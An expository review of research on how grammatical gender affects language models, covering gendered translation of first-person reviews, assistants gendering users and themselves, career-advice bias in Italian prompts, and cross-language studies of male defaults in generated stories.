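Human translators relied more on the product to choose a gender than machine translation did. They made almost all the beauty reviews feminine and none of the musical instrument reviews, while the machine translations of beauty reviews were roughly balanced. These differences are rough because there were only 14 reviews per product. Models seem to respond to some of the same cues as people. *What Triggers my Model?* (2025) found a noticeable overlap between the words that influenced a translation model's choice of gender and the words that people associated with gender.

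In the later study, Popović and colleagues gave the same reviews to GPT-4o mini, a version of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. When simply asked to translate, the models again used mostly masculine forms, and GPT-4o mini wrote both endings less often than the older GPT-3.5 had. When the researchers asked for a "gender neutral form for the first person", all three models used both endings more often, especially GPT-4o mini, which used a single gender in only about 20% of its translations.

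The translations contained many mistakes, and relatively few used both endings correctly throughout. Some gave both endings for one word and only the masculine for the next, as in *dobio/la* ("received") followed by *ljut* ("angry"). Others used the neuter for the writer, which can be offensive in Russian and Croatian, or gave two endings to words for objects, whose gender is fixed. One kept "he" for the writer's child but gave the child's verb both endings. Another wrote "I (they) highly recommend". The researchers suggest including examples in the prompt and ruling out neuter and plural forms, but they haven't tested this.

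### When a masculine translation is an error

If a professional translator and a model both write *kupil* ("I bought", masculine) for an unknown reviewer, calling only the model's version an error makes little sense. Rescigno and colleagues consider either gender acceptable when a person's gender is ambiguous, and say the bias lies in how much more often a system chooses one than the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) similarly argues that a single correct gender can't represent what a model should do in such cases.

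Others reject the masculine even in a single sentence. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) calls generic masculine translations "not acceptable" in its English-Polish guidelines. "The most outstanding students" must be translated as *najwybitniejsi studenci i najwybitniejsze studentki*, which names both men and women. Many of the human translations of the reviews would probably fail that standard too.

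The comparison with human translators supports judging ambiguous cases by their overall pattern. Any one masculine translation may be a reasonable guess, but a system that almost never uses the feminine will misrepresent many of the women whose reviews it translates. Human translators aren't an ideal benchmark, though, because their choices closely followed stereotypes about products.

The masculine is also harder to defend as a default in the first person. By convention, *il dottore* can refer to a doctor of unknown gender, but a Russian woman writing about her own purchase uses the feminine *kupila* ("bought"), so readers will take the masculine *kupil* to mean that a man wrote the review. The same problem arises when a chatbot has to guess its user's gender. Translating a test prompt can also add a gender that the original left open.

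Some translations are errors by any standard, because they contradict the original or change the writer's gender partway through. In the two reviews that indicated a female writer, every human translator used the feminine, while most translations by the conventional systems mixed genders. GPT-3.5 got the gender right in both reviews in Russian and in neither in Croatian.

A guess about gender can create work for the person it misrepresents, even when it isn't strictly an error. In *What the Harm?* (2024), 90 people corrected the gender in machine translations, and Dawkins and colleagues cite the study as evidence that women have more to correct.

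## The gender of the user and of the assistant

A translation into Russian or Italian may have to add a gender that the original left open, and people who write to a model directly in these languages often have to reveal their own. In English, "I'm interested in mathematics. What should I study?" doesn't reveal the writer's gender. In Italian, a man would normally begin *Sono interessato alla matematica* and a woman *Sono interessata alla matematica*, which makes the two requests a minimal pair that differs by one letter.

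As in the Russian reviews, the masculine isn't generic in the first person, so either ending is good evidence of the writer's gender. A user could avoid marking gender in Italian by writing *Mi interessa la matematica* ("Mathematics interests me"), but would have to think of it.

In many languages, the same problem arises again in the model's answer, which may need a gendered form for the user, the assistant, or both.

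| Language | User about themselves | Assistant to the user | Assistant about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *sono interessato* / *interessata* ("I'm interested") | *sei sicuro?* / *sei sicura?* ("are you sure?") | *sono pronto* / *pronta* ("I'm ready") |
| Polish | *posprzątałem* / *posprzątałam* ("I cleaned") | *próbowałeś* / *próbowałaś* ("you tried") | *zrobiłem* / *zrobiłam* ("I did") |
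| Hindi | *parh raha hun* / *parh rahi hun* ("I'm studying") | *kar sakte hain* / *kar sakti hain* ("you can do") | *kar sakta hun* / *kar sakti hun* ("I can do") |
| Hebrew | *ani me'unyan* / *me'unyenet* ("I'm interested") | *ata yakhol* / *at yekhola* ("you can") | *ani yakhol* / *yekhola* ("I can") |

Not every sentence shows the gender of the speaker or the person addressed. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021), a collection of Arabic sentences with their gender-switched versions, labels "I" and "you" separately for this reason. Its sentence for "I'm very happy" has a feminine adjective, which shows that the speaker is a woman. Its sentence for "I love you" does not show either person's gender in writing.

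Written Hebrew omits some of the gender cues that speech contains. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents a program for analyzing Hebrew grammar, explains that the masculine and feminine forms of a verb often differ only in vowel marks, which writers usually leave out. "I want" is *rotze* for a man and *rotza* for a woman, but without the marks the two are spelled the same. The program has to infer the gender from context, as would a chatbot that received the same sentence. The paper warns that the program may rely on stereotypes when it does this.

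### Recommendations that change with an ending

In a paper for the computational linguistics conference EACL, Benedetto and colleagues (2026) gave models Italian prompts that differed only in their gendered endings. The models recommended science and engineering less often after feminine prompts than after masculine ones. The endings alone produced up to 76% of the bias that appeared when the prompts used names.

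That percentage compares one bias with another:

Share = (bias with endings alone / bias with names) × 100%

Suppose science and engineering make up 60% of the recommendations for prompts with men's names and 35% for prompts with women's names, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the gap is 19 points when only the endings differ, that is 19/25, or 76%, of the original gap.

The share doesn't show how large the bias is, since gaps of 1.9 and 2.5 points would give the same 76%. "Up to" also means that 76% was the highest value, not a typical one. A name and a gendered ending largely give the same information, so a name might produce most of the bias by itself in a language where the request has no such ending. The remaining 24% is therefore not a measure of the effect of names.

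The direction of the result is unsurprising given research on names and stated gender. Due, Das and Andersen (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to suggest things that children aged 10 to 16 could become, using typical girls' and boys' names. The share of scientific or technical suggestions differed widely by name. The study covered English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi, which include languages with and without gendered forms for people. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), versions of Llama and Gemma steered men toward engineering, and women and transgender people toward social policy. Women and transgender users still received many social policy suggestions when the prompt emphasized a strong engineering background.

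The Italian experiment also shows that this can happen even when users don't mention their gender. An English speaker who worries about biased career advice can leave out her name, but an Italian speaker would also have to check her adjectives and participles, which can reveal her gender.

If the advice differs between prompts with *interessato* and *interessata*, the difference doesn't show which ending caused it. The feminine ending may have reduced the number of engineering recommendations, or the masculine may have increased it. A third prompt with *mi interessa* would help distinguish these possibilities, although it changes slightly more than the ending.

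### Corrections that stay the same

Gendered endings had little or no effect in a study of a different task, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examined how models respond when a request contains a factual error. The researchers put statements from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge into requests from a student preparing for an exam or a professor looking for papers. The student asks for search terms or study resources on the false statement, so the model can correct it or simply answer the request.

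The researchers used 537 false statements for each language. They varied the supposed source of each claim. For example, a student might have heard it from a teacher or a friend, or read it in a textbook or on the internet. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled four kinds of phrases in the answers: explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise and confirmation. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers.

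The Hindi and German prompts came in masculine and feminine versions. In Hindi, a student preparing for an exam wrote either *kar raha hun* or *kar rahi hun*, and a professor wrote either *ka professor* or *ki professor*. In German, only the professor's request changed, as in *Mathematikprofessor* and *Mathematikprofessorin*, because nothing in the student's request marked the student's gender. The results for the two versions were "very similar or the same" across the models and the four kinds of phrases.

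If the models had deferred noticeably more to men than to women, the experiment would probably have shown it, because it did detect other effects of who was asking and where the claim came from. Models pushed back less against a statement from a textbook than against one from a friend, and tended to refute students more explicitly than professors. They also behaved differently across languages, with five of the seven models using the most praise in Hindi, for example.

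The Hindi comparison sometimes changed a colleague's gender as well as the user's. Some of the professor's requests cite a colleague, and the Hindi words for "my" and "works" agree with that colleague's gender. The researchers made every gendered form masculine in one version and feminine in the other. The effects of the user's and the colleague's gender could in principle have cancelled each other out, though this couldn't explain the result for students who named no source.

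### Why the two tasks might differ

The most plausible explanation is that a question about what to study has many acceptable answers, while a question about a false statement has a factual one. Engineering, law and biology may all suit someone who likes mathematics, so a weak association between men and engineering can determine which one a model lists, but whether sunspots follow a particular cycle doesn't depend on the user's gender. Gender could still affect how politely a model corrects the user, but that requires a stereotype about how to correct women, which may be weaker in the training texts than the one about women and engineering.

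The prompts also differ in how much information besides the ending could affect the answer. In a short request for advice, the question is about the user. In the pushback study, the prompt adds an academic field, a role, often a source and a technical statement, and any of these may affect the answer more than *raha* or *rahi*.

A third possibility is that models lose the gendered ending when they reason in English. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Pushback in a Haystack* found that for most of the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, more than 98% of it was in English. A model that restates *kar rahi hun* as "the user is studying" has dropped the gender. But Mistral Small 4 reasoned in German and Hindi when the user wrote in those languages, and Aya Expanse has no separate reasoning stage. If English reasoning were the main cause, these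 two models should have reacted more strongly to gender than the others, and the researchers don't report that they did.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. The answers in the pushback study included recommended search terms and papers, but the researchers compared only how the models corrected or affirmed the statement. A model could refute men and women equally often and still suggest easier textbooks to women. Giving the same models both tasks in a single language would separate the effect of the task from that of the language. Hindi would be a good choice because a student who writes *kar rahi hun* ("I am doing") marks herself as female.

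*EuroGEST* provides independent evidence that models connect first-person endings with stereotypes. It tested 24 models with sentences such as the Polish *Odkurzyłem* and *Odkurzyłam* ("I vacuumed"). According to the University of Edinburgh, the models associated women most strongly with sentences about beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. Larger models showed the pattern more strongly than smaller ones. However, sentences based on the stereotypes that women are weak or that men are providers gave neutral or opposite results. The test measures associations rather than advice, but an association between the feminine ending *-am* and neatness could influence a recommendation.

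### Addressing a user who gave no cue

Such associations can also work in reverse, leading a model to guess the user's gender from the topic of a request. An English reply doesn't have to reveal the guess, because "you" has one form, but in Hebrew the model must choose a masculine or feminine form even to say "you can".

In a 2026 post about ProText, a collection of 640 texts for testing how models handle gender, Kotek describes English examples in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned a gender to the author of a text they were rewriting. A narrator who mentioned hunting or a visit to a barber could become "he", and a narrator with a husband could become a woman. The researchers noticed this alongside their main results and give no rate for it. The same models misgendered people in less than 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but they could still guess often when the text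 doesn't state a gender.

A chatbot writing in Polish or Hebrew to a user of unknown gender has much the same options as a translator. Gendered Innovations, a project hosted by Stanford University, warns that assistants may address users as male by default in such languages, but gives no figures. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often current chatbots do this in Hebrew, Arabic, Polish, Russian or Hindi.

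How easily a model can avoid guessing the user's gender depends on the language's rules for polite address. Russian *vy* takes a plural verb even for one person, so an assistant can use the formal *vy probovali* ("you tried") for a user of any gender. Hindi also has a polite pronoun, *aap*, but the verb used with it can still be marked for gender, as in masculine *sakte* and feminine *sakti* ("can"). In Polish, the usual words for a polite "you" are themselves gendered, *Pan* for a man and *Pani* for a woman, so switching to formal address usually shows which gender the assistant has assumed.

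In Hebrew, the form of address can affect how well people perform as well as whether they feel recognized. *האם השפה העברית מכשילה נשים?* ("Does the Hebrew language make women fail?") reports five experiments. In one, a mathematics test, addressing women in the masculine lowered their scores and effort, while addressing men in the feminine lowered their scores less, and not always significantly. The researchers then tried two forms intended to be more inclusive, the masculine plural and a slash between the masculine and feminine endings, and found the best outcomes when they addressed women in the masculine plural.

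According to VoxEU's *Gender neutral language and gender disparities*, the institute that runs Israel's college entrance exam replaced the masculine singular with the masculine plural in December 2009 because Hebrew speakers consider the plural more neutral. A tutoring chatbot could also use the plural, though it may sound less natural in a private conversation than in exam instructions. Nobody appears to have tested whether the form a chatbot uses affects how well its users learn.

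Users can also tell the assistant which forms to use. In Ynetnews' *Artificial intelligence inherits human bias, reinforcing gender stereotypes*, former Intel executive Dadi Perlmutter, asked about Hebrew, suggests that users ask a chatbot to take gender into account and store the request in its memory. This may work, but if the default is masculine, women have to ask for the correct form while men get it automatically.

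Once a user has written *sono interessata*, the model no longer needs to guess the user's gender. It can reply with the feminine *sei sicura?* but should give the same advice about engineering as it would have given to a man. The ending matters for the grammar of the answer but usually not for its content. A model that ignored gendered endings would avoid biased recommendations but would address women as men.

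### How an assistant refers to itself

Choosing the assistant's gender is a different problem from choosing the user's, because no fact about a person could settle it. The Polish words for an assistant also differ in gender, since *model* and *chatbot* are masculine while *sztuczna inteligencja* ("artificial intelligence") is feminine. An assistant that has just called itself *sztuczna inteligencja* might continue with the feminine *gotowa* ("ready") merely to agree with that noun, much as German *sie* can follow *die Person*.

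Languages also differ in how often an assistant must choose a gender for itself. In Polish, "I can help" is *mogę pomóc*, which doesn't mark the speaker's gender, so an assistant can write for some time before a past-tense verb forces a choice. In Hindi, even "I can" requires a choice between the masculine *sakta hun* and the feminine *sakti hun*. The Urdu future tense also marks the speaker's gender, as in the Urdu-speaking menstrual health chatbot's use of the feminine *karungi* ("I will do") for itself.

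One report suggests that the gender the assistant uses for itself may depend on the topic. In Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*, Karolina Drożdż describes asking ChatGPT in Polish for help choosing a cosmetic product, and it switched to a feminine form for itself. When she asked why, it replied that Polish speakers often associate feminine forms with "helping and advising", and that the masculine would be more appropriate for neutral, technical or scientific topics. Drożdż concludes that the model changes its identity to match the subject.

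This is a single anecdote. The article describes ChatGPT using the feminine in a conversation about cosmetics, but it describes no technical conversation in which ChatGPT used the masculine. The rest of the claim comes from the model's own explanation when asked why it had used the feminine. Language models can give plausible reasons for their wording that have little to do with how they produced it. If Drożdż used feminine verbs in her own messages, the model could also have copied them, as Dawidek argues models often do in Polish. Someone could test the claim by sending the same model many requests about cosmetics and about software, with no gendered forms in any of them, and counting the masculine and feminine endings it uses for itself.

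The English version of the article, a DeepL translation, repeatedly uses "he" for ChatGPT, probably because the Polish nouns are masculine. If so, the translation makes agreement with a noun look like a claim about the chatbot's gender.

It isn't clear how much an assistant's verb endings influence the people who use it. In *Designing Around Stigma*, one user thought of the computer running the chatbot as gendered, but five others called it a "machine", a "robot" or "AI", even though it wrote in a language with gendered verbs. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025) notes that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male, but that this can reverse when a description emphasizes abilities such as emotional support. It also cites evidence that an AI's assigned gender can affect behavior such as willingness to donate money. Those findings concern labels,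 voices and descriptions, which are much more noticeable than the difference between *zrobiłem* and *zrobiłam*.

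## Grammar, culture or training text as the cause

Suppose 80% of the doctors in a model's German stories are men, compared with only 50% in its English stories. Grammar is an obvious possible cause, but German and English texts also come from different societies, and a model learns each language from a different mix of books, websites and film scripts. The gap alone can't show which of these differences caused it.

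Each explanation makes predictions that researchers can test.

| If the main cause is | The share of men should |
|---|---|
| Grammar | change when only the gendered wording changes, and be higher where requests use masculine forms |
| Culture | follow local beliefs about who does what, and change when an English request names another country |
| Training text | differ between models that learned the same language from different texts, and between kinds of writing |

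Grammar, culture and training text overlap as explanations because a model learns about a culture mainly from texts, and grammar shapes those texts. Developers then train models further to make their answers more acceptable. If they do more of this training in English than in German, a model's answers in the two languages could differ even if grammar had no effect.

### Direct questions and scripts in five languages

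*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers about who performs a role with the characters they generate for it. The researchers first surveyed 695 people through Facebook: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Participants rated who most often performs each of 22 roles in their country, on a scale from −2 ("almost always done by men") to +2 ("almost always done by women"). The roles included occupations, such as engineer, and domestic activities, such as caring for the elderly.

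The American answers about occupations closely matched official employment statistics, with a correlation of 0.95. In India, the answers matched well for formal jobs such as doctor and secretary (0.89) but not for informal work, where official surveys undercount women.

The researchers then tested eight models. Five were general models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, and three were adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. Each model answered direct questions about who typically performs a role in a country. Each also wrote scripts and other media from requests that didn't mention gender, featuring, for example, "an American person working as a medical doctor". GPT-4o mini identified the main character's gender.

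The general models' direct answers mostly agreed with the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81. But the average male share across the 22 roles rose from 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the scripts. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. Six of the eight models shifted significantly toward men.

The size of the shift depended on the language. Kazemi and colleagues converted the average score into a male share:

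Male share = (2 − average score) / 4 × 100%

A script scored −2 for a man, +2 for a woman and 0 for a group or a person of unclear gender, so a score of 0 counts as half male.

| Language | Country named | Male share, direct questions | Male share, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | India | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Swahili | Kenya | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 40.8% | 50.3% |
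| English | United States | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| English | India | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| English | Kenya | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| English | Nigeria | 43.0% | 51.3% |

On the scale from −2 to +2, the shift toward men was 1.25 points larger in Hindi prompts than in English prompts about India. The corresponding difference was 1.00 for Yoruba, 0.40 for Swahili and 0.06 for Hausa, where it was not significant.

Part of the shift could come from how the researchers worded the direct questions. In the Hindi test, only the name of the role was in Hindi, while the instructions and answer options were in English. The script prompts were entirely in Hindi, so moving from questions to scripts changed the amount of English as well as the task. Comparing the Hindi scripts with the English ones avoids this problem, and the gap is still large, at 84% men in Hindi against 51% in English.

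Local beliefs don't explain that gap well. Models that could report roughly whom Indians expect to find in a role still wrote about far more men in Hindi. Naming India, Kenya or Nigeria in an English prompt also seems to have made no difference to the scripts. But the four English figures are identical to the first decimal place, which is very unlikely if the researchers calculated each one separately. They may have used one average for all four countries, in which case the table can't show whether the country mattered.

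Kazemi and colleagues favor training text as the explanation. Studies of film and television find about three male characters for every female one, and the researchers point out that film scripts and subtitles make up much of the narrative text available in Hindi and Yoruba. But they didn't examine the models' training data.

Their best evidence for this explanation comes from UlizaLlama3, a model adapted to Swahili using conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. In Swahili, all five general models wrote scripts with more men than their direct answers implied. UlizaLlama3 shifted toward women, though the shift fell just short of statistical significance. All six models received the same Swahili prompts, so Swahili grammar can't explain why UlizaLlama3 shifted in the opposite direction.

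### Instructions that overshot

Kazemi and colleagues also tried to correct the scripts with three separate instructions to the model: to provide balanced representation across genders, not to default to a male protagonist, and to match the real demographics of the role in the country named.

The first two made the scripts favor women in every model except UlizaLlama3. GPT-5.1's scripts had correlated moderately with the local surveys (0.45), but the correlation fell to −0.22 after the request for balance and −0.09 after the instruction not to default to a man. A successful request for balance should move the correlation toward zero, because a script with an equal chance of a man or a woman in every role would not follow the surveys. A negative correlation means the model tended to reverse local expectations.

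The request for realism avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably bring the scripts closer to the surveys. The researchers didn't test a control instruction unrelated to gender, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence to the prompt. Still, the model can switch from mostly men to mostly women after one added sentence, so it isn't following a rule of grammar.

### Hindi and Hausa against Yoruba and Swahili

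Kazemi and colleagues don't discuss grammatical gender, but their four local languages allow a rough test of its effect. Hindi and Hausa have masculine and feminine classes, while Yoruba has no gender classes. Swahili has many noun classes, but none is masculine or feminine, and words for women and men usually belong to the same one. Neither Yoruba nor Swahili has separate pronouns for "he" and "she".

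Hindi had the most men, followed by Yoruba, which has no masculine forms, and Hausa had the fewest. If grammatical gender were the main cause, Hindi and Hausa should have had the most. These results suggest that a strong male default doesn't require grammatical gender and that grammatical gender doesn't always produce one. But this is an inference from only four languages, and the prompts weren't equally open.

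The published example of a Hindi prompt is a request for a script in which an Indian *vyakti* ("person") appears as a doctor. *Vyakti* is masculine here, as is the verb form that agrees with it, *dikhaaya gaya* ("shown"). German models often matched a fictional person's gender to the grammatical gender of *die Person* or *der Mensch*, and the Hindi prompt could have a similar effect. Grammar may therefore account for some of the 84%, but measuring how much would require a differently worded Hindi prompt, which the study lacks.

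The Hausa example has a different problem. It appears to be plural, with "some Nigerians" working as doctors in the requested story, while the examples in the other languages are about one person. Hausa distinguishes masculine from feminine only in the singular, so the plural removes the gender marking that makes Hausa useful for this comparison.

A plural prompt could also hide a male default by producing stories about groups, which score 0. But male and female main characters were almost equally common in the Hausa scripts, with a male share of 50.3%, however many scripts had neither. The main analysis contained only 644 group stories, and there were about 6,600 Hausa scripts. Even if all the group stories were in Hausa and would otherwise have been about men, the male share would have risen only to about 55%. Mixed casts are harder to rule out, because a model asked about several doctors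 may include both women and men, and GPT-4o mini could label either as the main character.

The Yoruba result may be too high. Yoruba pronouns don't show gender and many Yoruba names suit both women and men, so a story may never reveal the main character's gender. GPT-4o mini may then have assigned one anyway, and translation systems often default to "he". The human check might not have caught this, because the annotators read English translations of the scripts, where a "he" could have come from the translation rather than the story. The same problem could also affect Swahili. The Yoruba version of one role also confused "cook" with "police officer", but one role out of 22 can't explain the overall result.

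### Tests across many languages

Testing more languages helps identify the cause only if the languages differ in the right way. Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, tested 24 open-weight models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. They measured how strongly the models associated women, men and nonbinary people with traits such as dominance, weakness and giftedness. The models showed traditional stereotypes to varying degrees, and their associations with nonbinary people differed substantially between languages.

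English is the only one of the six languages without masculine and feminine nouns. Any comparison of languages with and without grammatical gender therefore has English as its only example of a language without it, and English also differs from the others in the amount of text available and probably in how much developers have worked on bias. Testing more models can't solve this, because it adds no languages. Russian, Czech and Serbian are also closely related, so they don't provide three independent tests of grammar.

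*EuroGEST* covers a better range of languages, with 30 that include some with gendered forms, such as Polish, and some without, such as Turkish. The strongest associations were the same across languages. This suggests that they come from stereotypes many cultures share, or from texts and training the models share across languages, more than from a particular grammar.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) objects that *EuroGEST* treats grammatical gender as a person's gender. This objection would be serious for a noun like *die Person*, but it is weaker for the Polish sentences about vacuuming, where the verb ending does show the speaker's gender. Comparisons of strength face a more serious problem, because the test has to signal gender differently in different languages. A verb ending in Polish and "she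 said" in English may not be equally strong cues for a model.

Some of the clearest evidence against grammar as a complete explanation comes from comparing models within one language, where the grammar is the same for every model. In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, Derner and Batistič counted references to men and women in stories by several models. Czech and Slovenian both mark gender extensively, yet some models mentioned men and women almost equally often, and the balance varied widely between models.

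### Male animals in English stories

English stories about animals show that a masculine default can be strong even without gendered nouns. *Neutrality Bites* gave six models the beginning of a story in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, kitchen or store). The models wrote 23,800 continuations, and a program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

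| Author | Male | Female | No gender, or "it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

When a model gave the animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time. More than half of the few female animals were cats. The animal's setting did not have much effect, nor did the temperature, a parameter that controls how random a model's word choices are.

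The human figures come from 1,327 people surveyed by *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet. They continued only the river story, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, in which 32% of the animals were male and 3% female. The models made the animals male slightly less often than people did, but female only a little over a fifth as often. Their masculine default was stronger than the human one mainly because they often used "it" or repeated the animal's name where people made the animal female.

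The models could have learned this pattern from children's books. According to the University of Washington (2026), an earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books found that common animals were usually male, with exceptions such as cats, ducks and birds. But ScienceAlert reports that male animals were about twice as common as female ones in those books and almost 19 times as common in the models' stories. The books can't explain the full imbalance unless something in training magnified it.

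The two OpenAI models also differed when writing in English from identical prompts. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65% of stories and GPT-4o in 40%. The researchers suspect that later training affects how models assign gender, and that developers encourage neutral language to avoid bias. They couldn't rule out differences in the models' original training data or design.

Counting pronouns wouldn't work for the same experiment in German, because *er* for a bear (*der Bär*) and *sie* for a cat (*die Katze*) may only reflect the noun's grammatical gender. Names or words such as *Bärin* ("female bear") would be better evidence.

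### Bridges and other objects

Nouns for objects seem to offer a purer test of grammar's influence, because objects have no gender of their own. Lera Boroditsky and colleagues asked German and Spanish speakers to describe objects, including a bridge. German speakers, whose word *Brücke* is feminine, chose words such as "elegant" and "beautiful", while Spanish speakers, whose word *puente* is masculine, chose words such as "strong" and "sturdy". If grammatical gender can change how people think of a bridge, it could presumably also lead them to imagine a doctor as male.

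Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, failed to reproduce this result with either of two tasks. They concluded that the original finding was a statistical fluke or came from some undocumented feature of the procedure. Brand, Preininger and colleagues, in *Feminine fox, not so feminine box*, say the wider evidence depends heavily on the task and on whether the nouns refer to living things. Failing to find an effect for nouns that name objects, such as "bridge", therefore doesn't rule one out for nouns that name people, such as "doctor".

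Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, tried a version of the experiment on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The models gave adjectives to describe masculine and feminine nouns in ten languages. The researchers translated the adjectives into English, which removed their gendered endings, and trained a program to guess each noun's gender from them. Random guessing would be right half the time. With Mistral's adjectives, the program's accuracy ranged from 54% in Hindi to 69% in Greek.

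The program still worked, but less accurately, when it had learned only from the other nine languages. Its accuracy averaged 58%, ranging from 49% in Hindi to 63% in Portuguese. Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that models have similar biases about grammatical gender in different languages.

A simpler explanation is that masculine and feminine nouns tend to have different meanings. German nouns ending in *-heit* and *-ung* are feminine, and many are abstract, like *Freiheit* ("freedom"). French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish also share many feminine nouns for abstract ideas. A program could learn that adjectives for abstract ideas usually go with feminine nouns, and this pattern would carry over between related languages. Some of the nouns may also have referred to people, since typical adjectives for masculine nouns included "dedicated" and "brave".

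Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, tested this alternative using adjectives that accompany nouns for objects and ideas in Wikipedia. The ordinary relationship between a gender *g* and an adjective *a* averages over the meanings *n* of nouns that happen to have that gender:

p(a | g) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) × p(n | g)

If feminine nouns are more often abstract, that difference enters the formula through p(n | g). To remove it, the researchers estimated what would happen if nouns kept their meanings but all had the same gender:

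p(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) × p(n)

Here *do(G = g)* means assigning the gender instead of observing it. The second formula uses the same mix of meanings for masculine and feminine nouns, so any remaining difference in adjectives should come from gender.

The researchers applied this to German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Before they controlled for meaning, the relationship was significant, as in earlier work, but afterward it was close to zero and no longer significant. The method represents each noun's meaning as a list of numbers. If those numbers also captured some effects of gender, controlling for them could hide a real influence. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to attribute Mihaylov and Shtedritski's pattern to grammar.

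It also weakens the explanation that models default to the masculine because grammatical gender gives everything a male or female character. *Arzt* and *Tisch* ("table") are both masculine nouns, but writers also use *Arzt* specifically for men. A model can therefore learn to associate *Arzt* with men without learning to associate tables with them.

### Gender inside the model

Xiao and Li looked for this distinction in models' embeddings of Spanish and French nouns. They collected about 6,000 nouns for objects and ideas in each language, half masculine and half feminine. They averaged the embeddings of the masculine and feminine nouns separately and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of grammatical gender.

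If *d* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the part of an embedding *e* that points along it can be removed:

e′ = e − (e · d)d

The researchers used a separate scale, based on words associated with men and women, to measure how this changed the gap between masculine and feminine nouns. A good method should close the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects but keep the one between *profesor* and *profesora*, since those words also tell readers whether the teacher is a man or a woman.

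The direction was generally cleanest when the nouns appeared in short, fixed sentences rather than Wikipedia passages, where the topic also affects the embedding. With fixed sentences, removing the direction closed 96% to 99% of the gap for objects, depending on the model and language, but preserved 76% to 92% of the gap for occupations. The models therefore seem to represent much of a person's gender separately from a noun's grammatical gender, but not all of it.

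This means a masculine noun could suggest a man through its grammar alone, but it doesn't show that this happens in a chatbot's answers. Xiao and Li tested encoders, which represent text but don't write replies, and didn't examine any task in which a model invents a person. A more direct experiment would be to remove the grammatical direction while a model writes about *un profesor* and check whether it still makes the teacher a man. Spanish and French also have very similar gender systems, so the results may not apply to German or Hindi.

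### Designs that isolate grammar

The strongest designs use minimal pairs within one language. To test a masculine generic, they compare *einen Arzt* with both a gender-fair form and a neutral wording, in requests that leave the doctor's gender open. The best experiments with human readers make the same comparison.

The Italian prompts with *interessato* and *interessata* are also minimal pairs, but both endings reveal the user's gender, so they can't show how a model reads a masculine generic. In their study of pictures, Saeed and colleagues compared gendered nouns with their translations, so differences in meaning or training could also explain the results.

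Comparing wordings within one language can also show how much of a gap between languages grammar might explain. In the example of the German and English doctors, suppose a neutral German request produces 65% men, compared with 80% for the masculine German request and 50% for the English one. Changing the German wording then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point gap. The other 15 must have another source, such as stereotypes in German texts, differences in later training or an imperfect translation.

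Even the first 15 points depend on training text in one sense, because the model had to learn from text that *Arzt* often refers to a man. To find out whether grammar also shapes what a model learns, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same German texts, with neutral wording in place of the masculine generics in one set. If the copies responded differently to identical neutral requests, the difference would come from the grammar of the texts, not from the people or events they describe.

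Languages without gendered nouns or pronouns, such as Yoruba, help test whether grammar is the cause. The male share was about 21 points higher in the Yoruba scripts than in the English ones, even though the Yoruba prompts had no masculine endings. Unless the classifier's guesses produced much of that gap, a similar gap between German and English could also arise without grammatical gender.

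## Which default is wanted and how far models can be moved toward it

German stories have more male doctors than English ones. Whether developers should close this gap depends on what they want to keep the same across languages, and even a complete explanation of the gap wouldn't settle that. A model could use equivalent wording, include the same share of women, ask about gender equally often, or follow local usage equally closely. These aims can conflict even for a request as simple as *Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über einen Arzt* ("Write a short story about a doctor").

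### One request, four kinds of consistency

The closest German word to "doctor" is *Arzt*, but a story that begins with *der Arzt* leaves the doctor's gender less open than one that begins with "the doctor". To leave it equally open, the German story would have to avoid the noun. It could use the first person, since *Ich schloss die Praxis ab* ("I locked up the practice") doesn't show the speaker's gender, but that changes the kind of story the user gets. "The same wording" can therefore mean the same dictionary word or the same amount of information about gender, and in German a model often can't provide both.

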